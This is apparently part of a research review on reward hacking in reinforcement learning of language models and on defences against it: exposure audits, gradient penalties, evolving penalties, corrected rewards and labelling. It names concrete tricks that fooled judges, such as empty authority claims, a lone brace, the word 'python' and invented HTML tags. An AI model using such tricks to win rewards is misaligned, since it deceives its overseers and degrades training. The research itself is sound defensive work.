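Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't help either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the judge accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only one kind is correct, its verdicts are the same whichever kind that is. The answers, rewards and gradients recorded during training are therefore the same too. An update that makes B rarer reduces errors if A is correct, but reduces correct answers if B is correct. No method that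 relies only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. A remedy needs outside information about correctness, or an assumption about what wrong answers look like.

### Auditing the judge and the policy before training

A team can start by testing which known tricks its judge accepts. But a trick does no harm if the policy never tries it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine both rates in a score called exposure:

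exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. Before training, 2.13% of its responses were empty claims of authority, such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge accepted that sentence on 61% of problems, so the exposure was

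256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded responses per step

The judge accepted vague appeals to unnamed theorems even more often, 90% of the time. But only 0.59% of the policy's responses used them, for an exposure of about 1.4. The claim of authority should therefore spread first, and it did, at step 60. A formula fitted to earlier runs had predicted step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153.

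The main experiment had 36 runs of up to 300 steps, with seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The original policy used any of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks by fine-tuning it on examples, at a different rate for each group of tricks. They skipped this step in three control runs. They counted a trick as exploited when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

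Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most common trick in only 2. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be fooled. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was fooled in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it had been fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was fooled in one of three.

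All 12 runs used hard problems, which the policy had initially solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, no trick spread, although the judges accepted tricks just as often. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, which helps explain the difference. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, so each accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, so the advantage was only 0.7 and a trick was less likely to beat an honest attempt. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

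The audit takes little compute compared with training. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy used each trick in a sample of 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run. Testing the judges took about 12 hours on one small data-centre GPU. If a judge does badly, the team can choose another. The policy never exploited the one judge in the study that rejected nearly every trick.

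Blocking the most dangerous trick is less effective. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the trick that had spread first. In each run another trick spread instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one and 20 in the other. They ran four blocking tests, including these two, and exposure correctly predicted which trick would spread first in three of them.

The audit also predicts only the first exploit. Once one trick fills most of the answers, another can replace it if the judge accepts the new trick more often and the policy still tries it. The audit misses tricks that are not on its list, and a larger policy may find more of them. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained planted tricks, far more than ordinary training data would contain. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two tricks, in 3% to 3.8% of examples,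 and exposure predicted the first exploit every time. But they have not tested the method on tricks that a policy develops on its own.

### Limiting how hard the policy optimises

Once training starts, the usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which holds back improvements as well as exploits. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the size of the gradient instead:

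objective = expected reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

Here γ is the strength of the penalty, not the discount factor. The gradient is large when a small change to the network's weights would change the reward a lot. The penalty therefore steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward and towards flatter regions.

The argument for flat regions is that if two answers are almost the same, and so is their true quality, but the critic gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so the critic is less accurate there. The proof assumes that actions vary continuously and that true quality changes smoothly with them. Neither assumption fits maths answers well, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

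To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again from the same answers. The difference between the two gradients indicates which way the reward gets steeper. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

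Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on grade-school maths problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to get high scores by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows true accuracy after training, including for runs in which a rule checked the answers.

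| Regularisation | LLM judge, 0.5B policy | LLM judge, 1.5B policy | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every column. A KL penalty can reduce accuracy when the reward is reliable; under the rule, it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Even with the gradient penalty, policies trained with the LLM judge did worse than those trained with the rule and no regularisation. The results for the larger policy are less certain because they come from single runs.

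When the reward came from a preference model, the 3-billion-parameter policy's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty and 52.8% with the KL penalty. The same language model supplied the preferences and judged the final comparison, so this test can't detect mistakes in that model's preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues also studied a variant of the KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference model with the latest policy, as *DeepSeek-R1* did. They found that the gradient shrinks late in each period, so the replacements act as an indirect gradient penalty. On a summarisation task, replacing the reference raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the KL penalty instead couldn't match this gain. Replacing the reference made almost no difference for the strongest of the four models tested.

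The gradient penalty can't remove an exploit that works equally well in many wordings. If a preference model overrates flattery however the policy phrases it, small changes to the answer won't affect the score, so the exploit sits in a flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could encourage such exploits, though they didn't see this happen. In a small simulated choice task, however, Moya and colleagues found that wrong but accepted choices became more common during training with a gradient penalty.

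### Adding penalties as exploits appear

A broad restraint on training doesn't require knowing the particular exploits. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties instead target specific habits. A language model identifies these habits from the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for them. Over 200 training steps, it wrote 20 penalties for the counselling task and 15 for the stories. Here are some of the habits it found.

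| Task | Step | Penalised habit |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 5 | Telling patients what insight they have reached before they agree |
| Counselling | 37 | Asking several questions at once |
| Counselling | 47 | Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" |
| Counselling | 97 | Offering a menu of options instead of a direction |
| Stories | 40 | Raising the stakes to a cosmic scale |
| Stories | 95 | Having an opponent change sides immediately |
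| Stories | 175 | Inserting stray document fragments into the story |

Some habits, such as putting dashes between nearly every clause, disappeared within a few steps of being penalised. The first three in the table became rarer but lasted until the end of training. Across the whole list, the final counsellor averaged fewer than two habits per reply, compared with more than four for the counsellor trained without penalties.

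Penalised habits also seem to have returned in slightly different forms. At step 25, the model penalised unrequested scientific explanations of an exercise. It later added penalties for explaining the clinical reasons for an exercise (step 57), giving short lectures on symptoms (step 102), and explaining how a technique works (step 162). The policy may have been finding ways around each penalty, or the model may have been describing the same habit more than once, despite a check meant to prevent duplicates.

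In counselling, the penalties raised scores by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded these conversations, but two other models graded them too and found gains of 0.46 and 0.64. About half of the 0.45-point gain came from one of the five criteria, which measures natural wording and the absence of formulaic phrases. That score rose by 1.14 points, while clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19.

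The main overhead is checking all 512 answers at each training step, since the larger model writes the penalties in the background without delaying training. Exploits survive if they are too rare to appear in the sample or if the larger model rates them as good answers, as it might with convincing but wrong medical advice.

Penalties can also target features inside a model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a policy's answers before and after training and fit a new reward model that explains the difference. They split the reward model's score into many features and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. They then ignore or penalise these features in further training. They report much less hacking, with other abilities staying within 3% of the original model's. The method needs examples of each kind of hack, so it can't target one that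 nobody has noticed.

### Correcting for known error rates

Some errors are random, in the sense that the policy can't do anything to trigger them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that their effect depends on a single number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, so a correct answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect judge. Under GRPO, the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. When Rad and colleagues randomly flipped verdicts on Python programming tasks, training changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

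Their theory also predicts that training with a positive J reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect judge, but takes longer. The evidence is mixed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on programming tests was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of both correct and wrong programs, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of both. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that on grade-school maths, the gap in accuracy remained even with much more computation.

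A team that knows the error rates can correct the reward:

corrected reward = (verdict − share of wrong answers accepted)/J

For the judge above, an accepted answer now earns (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one earns −0.6. A correct answer earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. A perfect judge would give the same averages. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) builds a training method on this idea. The correction must come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

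The correction makes individual rewards noisier. It divides the variance added by the judge's errors by J², so at J = 0.1 that variance is 100 times as large as in the uncorrected verdicts. Someone also has to label enough answers to estimate the error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on maths when researchers estimated the rates for real reward models.

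The correction fails when the policy can trigger the judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, so J is 0.75, but it also accepts a lone brace 90% of the time. The corrected reward for any accepted answer is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, whether it is a solution or a brace. The rates measured before training stop applying as the policy switches to braces, because the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts rises towards 90% and J falls to about −0.1.

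In a controlled experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy didn't exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

A correction for a known bias can also be too weak or too strong. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) adjusted a critic's scores for answer length by four different amounts and used the results as rewards. The policy shortened its answers by 35% with no adjustment and lengthened them by 34% with the full adjustment. Neither change made the answers more correct.

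Another approach is to have the judge give a probability that the answer is correct, and use labelled examples to make those probabilities accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with about a hundred labels. Although the judge had no reference answers, training with this judge raised accuracy on a set of maths problems by 4.65 percentage points, as much as training with the answer key. On problems that the policy usually failed, the answer key worked better because the judge's probabilities were no longer accurate. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, so the method may be least reliable where a policy gains most from exploiting the judge.

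### Stronger and retrained judges

It matters which mistakes a better judge stops making, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves for choosing among several finished answers. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 80% of those and 5% of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers, it accepts 16 correct and 4 wrong, so an accepted answer has an 80% chance of being correct, however many answers the policy writes. If the judge accepted no wrong answers, every accepted answer would be correct. Even if it then rejected half of the correct ones, the policy would only have to write more answers before the judge accepted one.

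A critic that judges ordinary answers more accurately often improves training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi describe one comparison in which a model was far more accurate than a rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 percentage points. In another, adding a model to check the answers that a rule had rejected improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

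A stronger judge also can't fix poor instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions with a written rubric. A stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. With the rubric, leading language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

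Retraining a judge on the exploits a policy has found can work well against those exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge to reject strings that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that such answers had caused. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

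Baldo and colleagues had less success retraining their preference model. They added about 15,000 new comparisons between good replies and replies with the penalised habits to the original 30,000 or so. The model's accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy with it, the counselling score again rose and then fell while the preference score kept rising. The policy had mostly developed new habits. Retraining the preference model also meant restarting the policy's training, which evolving penalties avoid.

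### Labelling some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues show that a modest amount of reliable information about correctness can help. In their test, a 0.5-billion-parameter language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but the wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint was enough to pass. At first, the model gave a mix of correct, copied and rejected answers. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

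The researchers then revealed the true correctness of some accepted answers and added a correction to each update. It had two steps:

1. Find the change to the model's weights that would make the answers labelled wrong less likely.
2. Remove the part of that change that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate was growing.

If the acceptance rate keeps growing as before while wrong answers become rarer, accepted correct answers must become more common. The share of final answers that were correct was 97.2% with labels for every accepted answer and 95.2% with labels for a quarter of them.

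This task had one simple exploit, which the labels were bound to reveal. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled answers cover every exploit the policy uses and that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Exploits too rare to appear in the labelled answers may survive.

The number of labels needed depends on how many responses the judge accepts. In a run with 256 responses per step, labelling a quarter of the accepted ones would take about 13 labels per step if the judge accepted a fifth of the responses, and 64 if it accepted all of them. Over 300 steps, that is roughly 4,000 to 19,000 labels. The labels also have to be correct, because a labeller fooled by an exploit will approve it too.
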